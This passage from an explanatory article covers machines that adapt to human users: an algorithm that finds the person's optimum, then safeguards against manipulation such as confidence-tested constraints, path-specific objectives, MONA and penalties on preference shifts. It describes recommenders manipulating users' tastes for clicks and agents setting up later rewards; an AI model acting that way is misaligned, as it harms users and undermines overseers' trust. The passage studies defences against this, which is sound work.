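A designer can protect people more directly by giving the machine a different objective. *A Learning Algorithm That Attains the Human Optimum* (Isa, Ratliff and Burden, 2025) uses methods very similar to the steering machine's to find the pair of actions that is best for the person. The machine never observes the person's cost and, unlike the exoskeleton of Hafs and colleagues, doesn't estimate the person's cost function.

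The machine keeps a running estimate of the best pair, $(\hat h,\hat m)$, and updates it in rounds of two trials. In the first trial, it holds its number at $\hat m$ and records where the person settles, which becomes the new $\hat h$. In the second, it applies the rule

$$m=(h-\hat h)+\hat m,$$

using the old estimates, and its own number once the person has settled becomes the new $\hat m$. The person chooses the best point on each line that the machine offers, and those choices tell it where to look next.

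In the bar game, a machine that starts from (0, 0) would first hold its number at 0 and then copy the person. A person who responds optimally would go to −0.133 and then to 0.2, so the machine's next estimate would be (−0.133, 0.2). The following rounds would go like this.

| Rounds completed | Machine's estimate of the best pair | Person's cost at that pair |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | (0, 0) | 0.096 |
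| 1 | (−0.13, 0.20) | 0.047 |
| 2 | (−0.07, 0.48) | 0.013 |
| 3 | (0.03, 0.65) | 0.002 |
| 4 | (0.08, 0.72) | 0.0004 |

The estimates approach (0.1, 0.7), where the bar disappears. The person still looks for the lowest point on each curve. Because they do this consistently, one machine could steer them and another can find what is best for them.

Isa and colleagues tested the method on people recruited through Prolific, who tried to keep a circle as small as possible. Eighty people played the simplest version, in which the person and the machine each controlled one number. There were ten people for each of eight starting estimates spaced around the optimum, and each person played ten rounds of two 10-second trials. Another 60 people played three larger versions, 20 in each, in which the person, the machine or both controlled two numbers. The largest version needed five 25-second trials per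 round. In all four versions, the machine's estimates converged on the person's optimum and the cost at those estimates fell towards zero. In the simplest version, the estimates also closely followed a simulation of a person who responds optimally.

The researchers placed the optimum away from the middle of the screen, so people couldn't reach it by leaving the mouse there. They also excluded anyone who failed an attention check five times. To pass, people had to get close to the optimum, so the results apply to people who can do the task.

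The cost function in these experiments, $\tfrac12h^2+\tfrac12m^2$ (or its equivalent in the larger versions), made the machine's task easier. The best mouse position is the same whatever number the machine holds, so a person who responds optimally reveals that position in the first trial. Isa and colleagues say that pilot experiments with the cost functions from earlier studies, which lack this property, also converged, but they don't report the data.

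The researchers have no general guarantee yet that the method converges, and with the settings they used, it can fail even for a smooth, bowl-shaped cost. If the cost is $\tfrac12h^2-\tfrac32hm+\tfrac32m^2$ and the person responds optimally, the machine's estimates swing further and further from the optimum. Smaller steps might fix this, but a designer would have to know there was a problem. The researchers also assigned the cost themselves. They suggest testing the method on assisted walking next, because people tend to minimise the energy they use and researchers can measure it.

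### Limiting what the machine can gain

A company with its own goal may not want a machine that serves only the user. Regulators could restrict the rules the machine may use, but forbidding it to react to the person at all would leave the person worse off in the bar game. The machine's best choice would then be to hold its number at −0.08, which gives the person a cost of 0.108, compared with 0.096 when the machine steers them to its own optimum.

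Restricting the result of training is safer. *Preventing undesirable behavior of intelligent machines* (Thomas, Castro da Silva and colleagues, 2019) describes an algorithm that lets a designer define unwanted behaviour and limit how likely the trained system is to show it. The algorithm picks a candidate using part of the data and tests it on the rest. If the candidate fails, the algorithm returns no solution.

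Suppose the average harm to a person must be no higher than 0.080, with 95% confidence. In a test on 25 people, a rule gives an average of 0.076 with a standard deviation of 0.02. The upper confidence limit is about 0.083, so the rule fails. With the same results from 100 people, the limit would be 0.079 and the rule would pass. Some people may still fare much worse than the average, and the test only works if someone can measure the harm. The guarantee also assumes that future users will behave like those in the test, which is doubtful when people adapt to the machine. *Fairness Guarantees under Demographic Shift* (Giguere, Metevier and colleagues, 2022) extends the approach to populations whose make-up changes within known limits, but this doesn't cover every way people might respond.

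Another approach removes the machine's incentive to influence people. In *Path-Specific Objectives for Safer Agent Incentives*, Farquhar, Carey and Everitt (2022) start with a diagram of how a system's actions affect its score. The designer marks the parts that the system shouldn't use as a means to an end, such as a user's tastes, and trains the system only on effects that don't pass through them. In the earlier recommender example, a path-specific objective would score the second political video as if the first hadn't changed the user's tastes, so showing two cooking videos would score highest.

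This requires a good causal model, and a system with no incentive to influence people may still do so by accident, as the machine in the display experiment did at one adaptation rate. A related method, *MONA* (Farquhar, Varma and colleagues, 2025), rewards an agent for one step at a time during training, and an overseer judges how useful each step will be later. The agent then gains nothing by setting up a later reward, but the method depends on the overseer's judgement.

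A designer can also penalise changes in users' preferences directly. Carroll, Dragan and colleagues used past interactions to predict how users' tastes would shift under a new recommender, then penalised shifts beyond a range they treated as safe. In the example with two videos, the political plan gains 0.2 more clicks than the cooking plan by raising the user's chance of clicking by 0.6, so a penalty of more than a third of a click per unit of change would make cooking the better plan. In their simulations, recommenders trained with such a penalty avoided the unwanted shifts and still got engagement.

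The weakness of this approach is that it requires deciding which shifts are safe. A penalty on every change would discourage a recommender from helping someone discover a kind of music they come to love, while a looser penalty would allow some manipulation. *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* later compared eight ways of defining what a system should do when preferences can change. Each one either risked unwanted influence or made the system too cautious.
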